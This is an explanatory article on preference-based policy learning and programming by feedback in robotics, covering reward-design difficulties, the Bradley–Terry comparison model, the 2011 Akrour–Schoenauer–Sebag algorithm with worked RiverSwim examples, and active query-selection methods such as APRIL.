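# Preference-Based Policy Learning and Programming by Feedback in Robotics

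## Teaching a robot without a numeric reward

Preference-based policy learning and programming by feedback are methods for training a robot from a person's judgements of what it does. The robot attempts a task, usually badly at first, and a person says which of two attempts was better. A program uses a series of these answers to estimate what the person wants and work out a new way of acting, which the robot then tries. The person does not write a formula for success and does not need to be able to do the task. Both names come from work that a French research group published between 2011 and 2014. The wider family of methods is called preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, though researchers now use the latter term mostly for training language models.

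### States, actions, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of a machine by trial and error. For a robot arm that has to put a plate on a table, the *state* is the situation at one moment: the angles of the joints, the position of the plate, perhaps a hand resting on the tablecloth. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as a small movement of each joint. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action based on what it senses. One run of the policy, from the plate in the gripper to the plate on the table, is a *rollout*. The early papers call this a "demonstration", a word most roboticists reserve for a human performing the task for the robot to imitate. A recorded sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch of one is a *segment*.

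A *reward* is a number that a designer's formula attaches to each step, and the *return* is the total over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, give the standard definition, which for a policy π comes to

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1. E is the average over many rollouts, since runs of the same policy differ. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 when the plate touches the mat and 0 at every other step, with γ at 0.99. A plate that lands at step 20 gives a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and one that lands at step 40 gives about 0.67. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return.

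### Why the reward is hard to write

That formula gives the same reward for dropping a plate on the mat as for setting it down gently, and because it gives more for arriving early, a policy that slams the plate down will score higher than a careful one. The designer can add penalties for the force of impact, a crooked plate, and swinging past somebody's face, but each penalty needs a weight, and someone has to decide how much clatter to accept for each second saved. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to lay a table. They want a reward for that job to cover the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, which includes not pointing a knife at them.

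The weights in a reward function are awkward to tune. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk on the state of the field, noted that a slight change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, so designers end up adjusting it by trial and error. Some outcomes also have no natural numeric value. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of medical treatment that assigned a patient's death a reward of −60. The paper adds that in robot soccer, a corner is plainly better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

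Rewarding only success avoids the need to choose weights, but an arm that never gets a plate onto the mat by chance receives zero every time and has nothing to learn from. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. The robot must also be able to compute the reward from its own sensors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to do this. They warned that a rough approximation of the reward often leads to behaviour that scores well but is not what the designer wanted.

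### When nobody can demonstrate the task

The usual alternative is a demonstration, which often works for the plate. A person guides the arm by hand or steers it remotely, and the robot copies the recorded actions. In a variant called inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then trains the robot with that function.

Demonstration does not work for a swarm, the large group of small, unreliable robots that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had in mind. The expert knows what the robots should accomplish together but usually not what each one should do, and can hardly take the place of one of them. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant so that the colony gets its work done. Their 2012 follow-up, *APRIL*, describes the human in this setting as less an expert than a knowledgeable person who can only judge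 and rank what the robot does.

A single robot can raise a similar difficulty if its body is unlike ours. Teacher and robot usually have different degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), so the robot may be unable to reproduce the teacher's motion. Rollouts avoid this problem because the robot has already performed them. According to Akrour's talk, demonstration is limited even where it is easy, because it suits tasks that people already know how to solve and leaves the robot little room to find its own solution.

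### Why a person can still compare

People can recognise a good result that they could neither produce nor specify. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) used the example of an animated character's walk. Decades of work had not produced a formula for a natural gait, yet anyone can see at once whether a walk looks right. They asked people which of two results was better, instead of asking for marks, because a person's use of a numerical scale drifts. A seven at the start of a session may mean something different from a seven at the end.

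How much easier it is to compare than to rate is less certain than the method's popularity suggests. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people "in some domains", and their paid contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, each one or two seconds long. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) describe the idea that comparing is easier as an assumption behind the method's wide use.

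Some pairs of trajectories are hard for anyone to compare. Torne and colleagues point out that if one rollout puts the plate down faster and the other more safely, "which is better overall?" has no clear answer, and the comparison is even harder when the two clips come from different stages of the task. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore let a pair of trajectories count as incomparable, which is different from equally good. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors both options, then kept the ties as data and discarded the incomparable pairs.

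### The loop

All the methods share one cycle:

1. The robot acts, producing one or more rollouts.
2. The person responds to what the robot did.
3. The robot's software updates its model of what the person wants, so that the model fits the answers collected so far.
4. The software uses the model to find a new policy worth trying, and the robot proposes it by acting again.

The arm might lower the plate slowly in rollout A and bring it down with a clatter in rollout B. The person picks A. The model now gives a higher score to gentle contact, and the search finds a policy that moves quickly across the table and slows down just above it. The robot shows this as rollout C, and the person compares it with A, the best so far.

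These steps can run in sequence or in parallel. In the 2011 algorithm, the robot shows one policy, waits for the expert to rank it, and only then looks for the next. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected answers and fitted the model at the same time. The model in step 3 is usually a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour to agree with the recorded comparisons. Some methods do without it. *OHP-RL* (2026) contrasts methods that first infer a reward with more recent ones that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

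The person's task can be simple. In a window-opening experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers watched pairs of animations side by side and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose between them. They compared 20 pairs after every 10,000 steps of training for the first 200,000 steps, giving 400 answers in all. The screen showed each segment's cumulative reward as a "soft reference", so the volunteers were not judging by eye alone.

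### Three kinds of response

A comparison is one of several kinds of feedback a person could give at step 2. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions, with a household robot as one example. Three kinds of feedback matter most here.

With *evaluative feedback*, a person rates how good the robot's behaviour was but doesn't indicate how to change it. For example, they might give the robot four out of five for laying plates, or press a button for "bad".

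*Comparative feedback* puts two behaviours in order. The person says that A was better than B without saying whether either was any good.

With *corrective feedback*, a person tells the robot how to change its behavior. The correction may be relative, as in corrective advice, where the person tells the robot to do more or less of something (such as "slower"), or absolute, where the person supplies the action or path the robot should have taken.

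These types of feedback overlap. A comparison is also a kind of evaluation, and a correction implies a comparison, since a person who redirects the robot's arm presumably prefers the new path to the old one. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) therefore treat the corrected path as better than the one the robot had planned, without assuming that it is the best path available.

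### From comparisons to scores

To learn from comparisons, a program needs an assumption about how the answers depend on what the person wants. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that the person has a hidden *utility function* u that gives every rollout a score. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

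The last expression applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the difference between the two scores, called the *preference margin*. When the margin is zero, the predicted probability is 1/2, and it approaches 1 as the margin grows. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

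Suppose the reward model gives the gentle rollout A a score of 2 and the noisy rollout B a score of 1, a margin of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Once the person answers, the program computes the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to that answer. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person prefers B. Training changes the scores to reduce the total loss over all recorded answers. Each answer's effect on the margin is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other answer. Here, choosing A widens the margin in proportion to 0.27 and choosing B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so the less expected answer has about 2.7 times the effect.

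The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 and the same losses, so comparisons determine differences in score but not the zero point. A rollout with a score of 2 may still be bad, since A and B may both have chipped the plate. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by rescaling the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. The choice of zero point can affect the robot's behavior. When a rollout's score is the sum of its step rewards, adding a constant to every step doesn't change a comparison between clips of equal length. But if the robot can end the task early, a positive constant encourages it to delay and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly.

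The size of the differences is also partly a convention. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues multiply the scores by a rationality coefficient β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the answers are random, at β = 3 the example's margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.95, and as β grows without limit the chance of an error approaches zero. The probability depends only on the product of β and the margin, so the answers alone cannot distinguish a careful judge who sees small differences from an erratic judge who sees large ones.

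Instead of the logistic curve, Brochu and colleagues used the older Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which normally distributed noise disturbs each score before the person compares them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.76, close to the logistic curve's 0.73. Wang and Fitzgerald also use a normal curve.

### Where the methods came from

Brochu and colleagues worked on computer graphics, where an artist who wants a surface to look like brushed metal has to set several interacting sliders with names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". Their program showed the artist two or more rendered images, asked which was preferable, and used the answer to choose the next images. It aimed to find the settings the artist liked best, without learning the artist's preferences across all settings. In simulated tests with 50 queries, the method found the best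 settings for two and four parameters, but not for six.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag brought a similar loop to robotics in 2011. The difficulty was that a robot's policy can have thousands of parameters. They worked on swarm robotics, and in a talk on the work, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag (2013) pointed to Symbrion, a swarm project that ran from 2008 to 2013. The group wanted to avoid using a simulator because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and manufacturing differences between the robots make the simulation inaccurate. Every trial therefore had to run on the robots themselves, and the expert could judge at most a couple of hundred trials.

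At the same conference in 2011, a German group presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), which it expanded the following year into the formal framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues. The French algorithm ranks whole behaviours, while the German one learns to rank the actions available in each state. The framework starts from a person's preferences between trajectories and does not require every pair to be comparable. It also needs a definition of when one *policy* is better than another. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, which shares its main title with the 2012 paper, call one policy better if its rollouts win more than half of their comparisons with the other's, and note that this definition can produce cycles. For example, the first of three policies might have rollouts worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second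 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach of these early systems but replaced the simple scoring functions with deep neural networks, trained on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2026, Torne and colleagues still used the Bradley–Terry loss, to train a reward model that scores camera images on whatever criterion the person names, such as speed or carefulness. One of their tasks is to put two plates, cutlery and a cup on a table.

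## Preference-based policy learning: ranking behaviours the robot has shown

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues published an algorithm that trains a small robot using only the robot's own sensors and a person's rankings. The robot has no map, no simulator, and no way to measure its distance from its goal. The person, whom the paper calls the expert, ranks whole rollouts. A program learns a score from these rankings and uses it to screen new policies, so that the expert does not have to watch them all.

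### The four steps

The expert begins by comparing two rollouts. Most random policies do nothing interesting and are hard to rank, so the program selects the first two for variety. The first is the random policy whose sensor and motor readings are spread most evenly over different situations, and the second is the one that has least in common with the first. After that, each cycle has four steps:

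1. The robot runs a new policy for a fixed number of time steps, and the program adds the rollout to an archive.
2. The expert places the new rollout in the ranking of everything in the archive.
3. The program fits a score to the whole ranking.
4. The program searches for a policy that scores well and also differs from those in the archive. The robot shows that one next.

Step 2 can take more than one comparison. An expert may need up to six to place a rollout in a ranked list of 38, even when comparing it each time with the middle of the part that remains. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues describe a version that requires less of the expert, who says only whether the new rollout is better than the best so far.

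### Describing a rollout by its sensor log

The program needs a numerical description of each policy before it can score it. The policy's own parameters are an obvious choice. In the 2011 robot experiments, the policy was a neural network with 121 weights that turned sensor readings into motor commands, and a program could try to learn which combinations of weights the expert likes.

The expert judges behaviour, which does not change smoothly with the network's weights. As Akrour and colleagues explain, a small change in the weights may make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, and the rest of the run then takes place somewhere else. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. If two neurons in the network's middle layer swap places along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the robot acts as before. A score computed from the weights could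 rate these two policies differently even though they behave identically.

Akrour and colleagues therefore used what they called a *behavioural representation*, which describes a policy by what the robot sensed and did while running it. At each time step the robot logs its sensor and motor values, and the program sorts these readings into clusters as they arrive. A reading belongs to a cluster if each of its values is within a threshold ε of the cluster's corresponding value. A reading that fits no existing cluster starts a new one. The description of the rollout is the share of time steps spent in each cluster.

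For example, with ε set to 0.45, as in the experiments, a robot with one distance sensor and one motor might log four readings: (0.0, 1.0), (0.1, 0.9), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2). The first reading starts cluster 1, and the second joins it because neither value differs by more than 0.1. The third differs from cluster 1 by 0.8 on the sensor, so it starts cluster 2. The fourth is close to cluster 2 on the sensor but 0.7 away on the motor, so it starts cluster 3. The description of this rollout is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

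Nobody has to specify which features of the task matter, and the robot can compute the description on board. When a later policy leads to new situations, the program adds clusters to the list and sets their values to zero for earlier rollouts, so old and new descriptions remain comparable.

The number of clusters grows quickly as ε shrinks, which Akrour and colleagues considered the method's main limitation. If the readings vary in five independent ways, halving ε can multiply the number of clusters by 2⁵, or 32. With ε at 0.45, the experiments produced fewer than 1,000 clusters. The description also leaves out order, so two rollouts that pass through the same situations in a different order look the same. If two places give the same sensor readings, no choice of ε will separate them.

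### Fitting a score to the ranking

The score is a weighted sum of the time shares. If μ is the list of shares for a rollout and w is a list of weights, one for each cluster, then

J(μ) = ⟨w, μ⟩ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

A large positive weight means that time spent in that cluster goes with a higher place in the ranking. To find the weights, Akrour and colleagues used a *ranking support vector machine*, a standard tool for learning to put things in order. It solves this problem:

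minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to ⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert ranked rollout i above rollout j.

Without the ξ terms, the constraint requires each better rollout to score at least 1 more than each worse one. The ξ terms, called *slack*, allow exceptions. If rollout i beats rollout j by only 0.7, the slack for that pair is 0.3, and the constant C sets the penalty for each unit of slack. The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small. This is needed because there may be hundreds of clusters and only a few dozen ranked rollouts, so many sets of weights would reproduce the ranking. The program takes the smallest set that does so, which tends to spread credit over several clusters rather than give it all to one.

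*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the ranking machine's penalty for one comparison as max(0, 1 − d), where d is the margin by which the score favours the rollout the expert preferred. This penalty is zero once the margin reaches 1, whereas the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model is still 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training with the log loss continues to push the two scores apart. The ranking machine also gives no probability that the expert will prefer one rollout to another. Slack lets it tolerate an inconsistent answer, but it does not model how often the expert makes mistakes.

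The weights reflect only how the rollouts shown so far differ from each other, and are not estimates of reward. Reaching the middle of a maze may have a high weight while most rollouts stay near the entrance, then lose it once they all get that far. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the value of a state under the best policy is fixed, and estimates of it rise as the robot finds better policies.

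A ranking of t rollouts gives t(t − 1)/2 pairwise constraints, so 39 rollouts give 741. Splitting a ranking into pairs discards some of its structure. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best item from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested both approaches on simulated robot-arm tasks. The judge was a vision-language model (a pre-trained model that takes images and text and answers in text), which ranked three, four or five camera images at a time by how far the task had progressed. One reward model learned from the full rankings, and another learned from all the pairs they implied, using the Bradley–Terry loss. In two of the three tasks, one of these two approaches had the highest success rate among the preference-based methods, and the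 best full-ranking version averaged 86%. Neither was clearly better throughout, so the 2011 decision to use pairs does not look like a serious weakness.

### Searching for the next policy

The score applies to behaviour, but the program can only change the network's weights. It has no formula for predicting behaviour from weights, so it has to run the robot to find out what a given set does. This rules out methods that follow the slope of the score, so Akrour and colleagues used an *evolution strategy*, a form of guided trial and error. The program makes seven random variations of the best current weights, the robot runs each one, and the program keeps the best as the starting point for the next round. If a round brings an improvement, the spread of the variations grows by a factor of 1.5. Otherwise it shrinks by about 10%. After ten rounds in the maze experiment, or five in the experiment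 with two robots, the robot shows the expert the behaviour that the best weights produce.

The program judges the candidates by

F(μ) = J(μ) + α E(μ)

where E measures novelty and α is its weight. To get E, the program compares the candidate with each archived rollout and takes the lowest value of

Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) √(b + c))

Here a is the number of clusters that only the candidate visited, b the number that only the archived rollout visited, and c the number that both visited. If each rollout visited eight clusters and they had none in common, Δ is 16/8, or 2. If they had four in common, Δ is 0.5, and if they had all eight in common, it is −1, the lowest possible value. Because E uses the lowest Δ, a candidate counts as novel only if it differs from every rollout the expert has already seen.

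The program adjusts the weight α after each new rollout. If the rollout improves on the earlier ones, the program multiplies α by a constant c greater than 1 (unrelated to the cluster count above). Otherwise it divides α by c^(1/p), so p failures cancel one success. With c = 2 and p = 4, for example, a success doubles α and each failure reduces it by about 16%. Novelty therefore counts more while the robot is improving, and the score counts more after a run of failures.

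### A worked case: RiverSwim

RiverSwim is a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. A swimmer starts at the left end of a row of N positions and has to reach the right end. The policy fixes one action, left or right, for each position. The swimmer moves right until it reaches a position where the action is left and gets no further, so that position describes its whole behaviour. In this version, the description records only whether the swimmer visited each position. A policy that reaches position 5 is described by (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and its score is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅. The expert always prefers the policy that gets further.

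Suppose the expert has ranked three policies, which reach positions 2, 5 and 6. The policy that reaches 5 must score at least 1 more than the one that reaches 2. They differ only at positions 3, 4 and 5, so

w₃ + w₄ + w₅ ≥ 1

The policy that reaches 6 must also beat the one that reaches 5, so w₆ ≥ 1. Together, these two conditions guarantee that 6 beats 2. The program then finds the weights that satisfy both conditions with the smallest sum of squares. Putting the first condition's total of 1 on a single position would make the sum of squares 1, while dividing it equally among positions 3, 4 and 5 makes it 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3. Those positions therefore get a weight of 1/3 each, and position 6 gets a weight of 1. All the other weights are zero because the ranking doesn't depend on them. As long as C is at least 1, using slack would add more to the objective than it removed.

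The three ranked policies now score 0, 1 and 2, which matches the expert's order. But a policy that reaches position 7 also scores 2. No archived policy has been to position 7, so that position has zero weight, and a search guided by the score will not favour the better policy. The same problem occurs in any task when the robot enters a situation it has not met before.

The novelty term breaks the tie. The table shows the criterion F for four candidates, with α = 1 and α = 3.

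| Position reached | Score J | Novelty E | F with α = 1 | F with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −1.35 |
| 6 (in the archive) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.77 | 1.23 | −0.31 |

With α at 1, the policy that reaches 7 ranks highest. Above about 2.6 the ranking changes, and at 3 the top policy is one that turns back at the first position, simply because it resembles nothing in the archive. So the search needs some novelty to make progress, but too much outweighs the expert's preferences.

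Akrour and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges on this problem. In the proof, the program varies a policy by flipping each of its N actions with probability 1/N. The chance that a variation gets one position further than the best so far is at least 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. With ten positions that is 3.7%, or about one variation in 27. If α is small enough, the program will pick the improved policy over any that falls short of it, and repeating this eventually gets the swimmer to the end. The proof covers only RiverSwim, assumes an expert who never makes a mistake and a row of positions in which further is always better, and offers no guarantee for a robot with a neural network and noisy sensors.

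### The maze and the two robots

Akrour and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks, averaging the results over 41 runs, and compared it with two simpler methods. The *expert-only* method uses the evolution strategy without a learned score, so the expert judges the candidates directly. *Novelty search* uses no preferences and always shows the candidate that differs most from its nearest neighbours in the archive.

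The first task was a two-dimensional RiverSwim on a grid of four by four squares, with 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner and stay there. There are 4¹⁶ possible policies, over four billion, but only 6,334 distinguishable behaviours. Novelty search found an optimal policy after about 20 rollouts, while the preference-based algorithm took about 30. With so few behaviours, trying something different each time is enough to come across a good one. But novelty search did not build on what it found, and in the first 100 rollouts it produced two optimal policies on average, against about 25 for the preference-based algorithm.

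In the second task, the robot had to reach a target in a maze of 6.4 square metres. Its eight infrared sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so they could not distinguish between places away from the walls. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, about twice as many as a known route to the target would take. The preference-based algorithm reached the target after the expert had seen an average of 39 rollouts, compared with 140 for the expert-only method. It needed fewer because its learned score filtered out unpromising policies before the expert saw them.

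In the maze, Akrour and colleagues also tested the behavioural representation directly by fitting the score to the network's 121 weights instead. The algorithm then did no better than the expert-only method. Novelty search did worse than both, which suggests that its success on the grid depended on the small number of behaviours there. Choosing the first two rollouts carefully made little difference, since random ones gave the same results after the first few cycles.

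In the third task, two robots running the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. Most policies made them wander apart, and the robots could hardly distinguish each other from obstacles with their sensors. The preference-based algorithm needed about a tenth as many rollouts as the expert-only method, its largest gain in the three tasks. The comparisons are harder to interpret because the robots started from random positions, so a good rollout may be due to a lucky start. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between rollouts from different starting states.

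The need for an explicit novelty term has come up again with neural reward models. Many later methods dropped the term and relied instead on disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same answers to produce varied behaviour. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found in *PB²* that such networks end up nearly alike, and that a robot trained on them can get stuck on a mediocre policy. They train three policies at once. One maximises only the learned reward, and the other two also get a bonus for behaving in ways that a classifier can tell apart. These two receive the bonus only while their learned return is at least 90% of the first policy's, which guards against the failure in the last column of the table above.

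The benefit in PB² depends on how reliable the answers are. In the experiments, a program supplied all the answers. When it answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other, the three policies reached a return of about 750 on a simulated walking task, against 400 for a leading method that trains one policy. When its answers were always correct, the two methods performed about equally. In a navigation task, the three policies did much better after four answers, but the single policy was slightly ahead after ten.

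### A simulated robot and a simulated expert

The 2011 experiments had the same limitation, because a formula emulated the expert's preferences in all three tasks. In the maze, it favoured the rollout that came closer to the target or reached it sooner, and treated differences of less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps as ties. With two robots, it counted the tiles that either robot explored while they were near each other. The runs also took place in a simulator called Roborobo, although the method was meant to work without one. Akrour and colleagues gave reproducibility as the reason. The algorithm used only the sensor and motor log, not the simulator's internal information, so the tests show that the log is enough to learn from. They leave open whether people can rank the rollouts consistently and whether a physical robot could complete the training in a reasonable time.

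Robot time is a concern because the figure of 39 includes only the rollouts that the expert saw. Before each one, the robot had to run 70 candidates, seven in each of ten rounds. The maze therefore took more than 2,500 runs, compared with 140 if every candidate goes straight to the expert. The extra runs take only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they would mean wear, battery changes and somebody to put the robot back at the start.

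Counting rollouts may also overstate how much work the expert saves. Fully ranking 39 rollouts by the halving method described earlier can take up to 171 comparisons, and the expert has to remember the earlier rollouts or watch them again. The lighter version, with one comparison per rollout, avoids most of this work.

Even so, the early methods needed few answers by later standards. In the 2024 talk, Akrour said that preference methods based on deep neural networks need 500 answers or more, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that chose their queries actively. The tasks differ, however, and the early methods used simple policies and compact descriptions. In the later *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried a version of the approach on a physical robot with a human judge. They taught the robot to drive up to another one with about six answers per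 run, but they had to define its 16 possible states by hand and found that they had to account for the judge's mistakes.

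## Choosing which behaviour to show the person next

If the robot always showed the policy with the highest learned score, that policy would tend to resemble the best one so far, and the person's verdict would be easy to predict. A predictable answer barely changes the model but takes just as much of the person's time. The 2011 algorithm relied on its novelty bonus to avoid this. Later algorithms choose the *query*, the rollout or pair of rollouts shown to the person, by calculating how useful the answer is likely to be.

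### Expected utility of selection

Suppose a program describes each rollout of the plate-carrying arm by its speed and its smoothness, and does not yet know which of these the person wants. It considers two weightings equally likely: (1, 0), where only speed counts, and (0, 1), where only smoothness counts. The best rollout so far is (0.6, 0.6), which is worth 0.6 either way. The robot could show one of two candidates next:

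| Candidate | Utility if only speed counts | Utility if only smoothness counts | Expected utility | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| (0.65, 0.65) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The candidate with the higher expected utility is (0.65, 0.65). The person would prefer it to the current best under both weightings, so the robot would gain 0.05 but learn nothing about which weighting is right. The fast candidate is worse on average than the current best, but the person keeps whichever of the two is better. The best rollout would then be worth 0.9 if speed counts and still 0.6 if smoothness counts. That averages 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the other candidate, so the robot should show the fast one.

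This average is the *expected utility of selection*. For a candidate x and the best rollout so far, x*, it is

EUS(x) = E[ max(u(x), u(x*)) ]

where E averages over the utility functions u that the program still considers possible. Unlike a novelty bonus, the expected utility of selection favours an unusual rollout only if some plausible utility function rates it highly.

### Expected posterior utility

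The person's answer may also point to a behaviour better than either of the two shown. The *expected posterior utility* of a query includes this benefit. For each possible answer, the program updates its beliefs and finds the best available behaviour under them, then averages the results. Suppose the arm can also produce a slow, smooth rollout, (0.2, 0.9). If the person prefers (0.6, 0.6) to the fast candidate, the program infers that smoothness matters and switches to the smooth rollout, worth 0.9. The query therefore has an expected posterior utility of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the expected utility of selection. The expected posterior utility is always at least as high as the expected utility of selection, but it takes longer to compute because the program must search for the best behaviour for every possible answer to every possible query.

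Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that this extra work is often unnecessary. They studied systems that recommend products, where the program chooses every option it shows. If the user always picks the option they prefer, the set with the highest expected utility of selection also has the highest expected posterior utility.

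The proof takes any set of options and replaces each option with the behaviour that would be best if the user chose that option. In the example, this replaces (0.6, 0.6) with (0.2, 0.9). The new pair has an expected utility of selection of 0.9, equal to the old pair's expected posterior utility. In general, the new set's selection value is at least as high as the old set's posterior value, so no posterior value can exceed the highest selection value. A set with the highest selection value has a posterior value at least that high, so it also has the highest posterior value.

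Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) reported in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, a summary of the work, that finding the best query among 506 products took two weeks with the posterior measure and two days with the selection measure. A search that repeats the replacement step took 0.05 seconds but can settle on a set that is not the best. When users' errors follow the logistic curve, the set with the best selection value is still close to the best query. All these results apply to planning only one question ahead.

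### APRIL

In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues adapted the expected utility of selection to robot policies and used it in place of the novelty bonus. With a weight for every cluster of sensor readings, they could not average over every possible weighting. Their program instead fits the ranking machine twice for each candidate, once on the assumption that the candidate beats the best rollout so far and once on the assumption that it loses. This gives two lists of weights, w⁺ and w⁻, and the candidate's approximate value is

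⟨w⁺, μ⟩ / F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, μ*⟩ / F(w⁻)

where μ and μ* describe the candidate and the best rollout, and F is the quantity that the ranking machine minimises. F is small when the assumed answer fits easily with the earlier ones, so 1/F serves as a rough measure of how likely that answer is. If the policy's rollouts vary, the program averages the value over several of them.

In the RiverSwim example, the learned score was the same for a policy that reaches position 6 and one that reaches position 7. APRIL averages over two cases for the unvisited position 7, which are equally likely under the 1/F measure. If the position is good, the new policy scores 3, and if it is bad, the person keeps the old policy, which scores 2. The average is 2.5, compared with 2 for showing the old policy again, so the criterion favours the new position without a separate bonus.

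Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated problems, with a formula standing in for the expert. In the first, the policy set a cancer patient's drug dose over 12 months, and the formula ranked treatments by the sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end, lowest first. In the second, a car with a weak engine had to rock back and forth to get up a hill. APRIL needed about 15 rankings on each problem to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's trajectory. A standard evolution strategy without a learned model never performed as well.

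These results show that a few comparisons can replace a demonstration on small problems. They do not show how much the choice of queries contributed, because Akrour and colleagues did not run APRIL with random queries on either problem. They did compare the criterion with random selection on an artificial task, where the goal was to find a good point among 1,000. The criterion worked well, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100. The guarantee for product recommendations does not apply to APRIL, because APRIL relies on approximations and always keeps the best rollout so far as one of the two options.

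### Short segments and beliefs about the policy

The same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, reduced what the expert has to watch in each query to two short segments, each usually ten time steps long. Both segments start from the same state, so neither can look better just because it began in a more favourable one.

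Their program has no utility function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the segment that is closer to what this policy would have done. If d(A) and d(B) are the expected distances of the two segments from the target policy's behaviour, the probability of preferring A is

P(A over B) = Φ( [d(B) − d(A)] / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the expert errs. From the answers, the program computes a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the policy's parameters. It can then draw plausible policies directly from the posterior, without first learning a score and searching for a policy that does well on it. To do this it must simulate what each policy would do, which the French group had hoped to avoid.

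Wilson and colleagues tried two ways to choose queries. In *query by disagreement*, the program draws two policies from the posterior and shows their segments if they differ enough. In *expected belief change*, it generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most, which takes about ten times as much computation.

The benefit of active selection depended heavily on the task. On the same hill-climbing car problem, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Active selection also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. However, 25 random queries were enough for a two-link acrobat robot, and the methods differed little in balancing a bicycle. Random queries do badly when most policies behave almost identically, because the expert then sees many pairs that are hard to tell apart. A program answered the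 queries in all four tasks.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied active queries to driving. Their program represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It constructs each pair of trajectories from scratch, including the movements of the other cars, to rule out as many hypotheses about the weights as possible.

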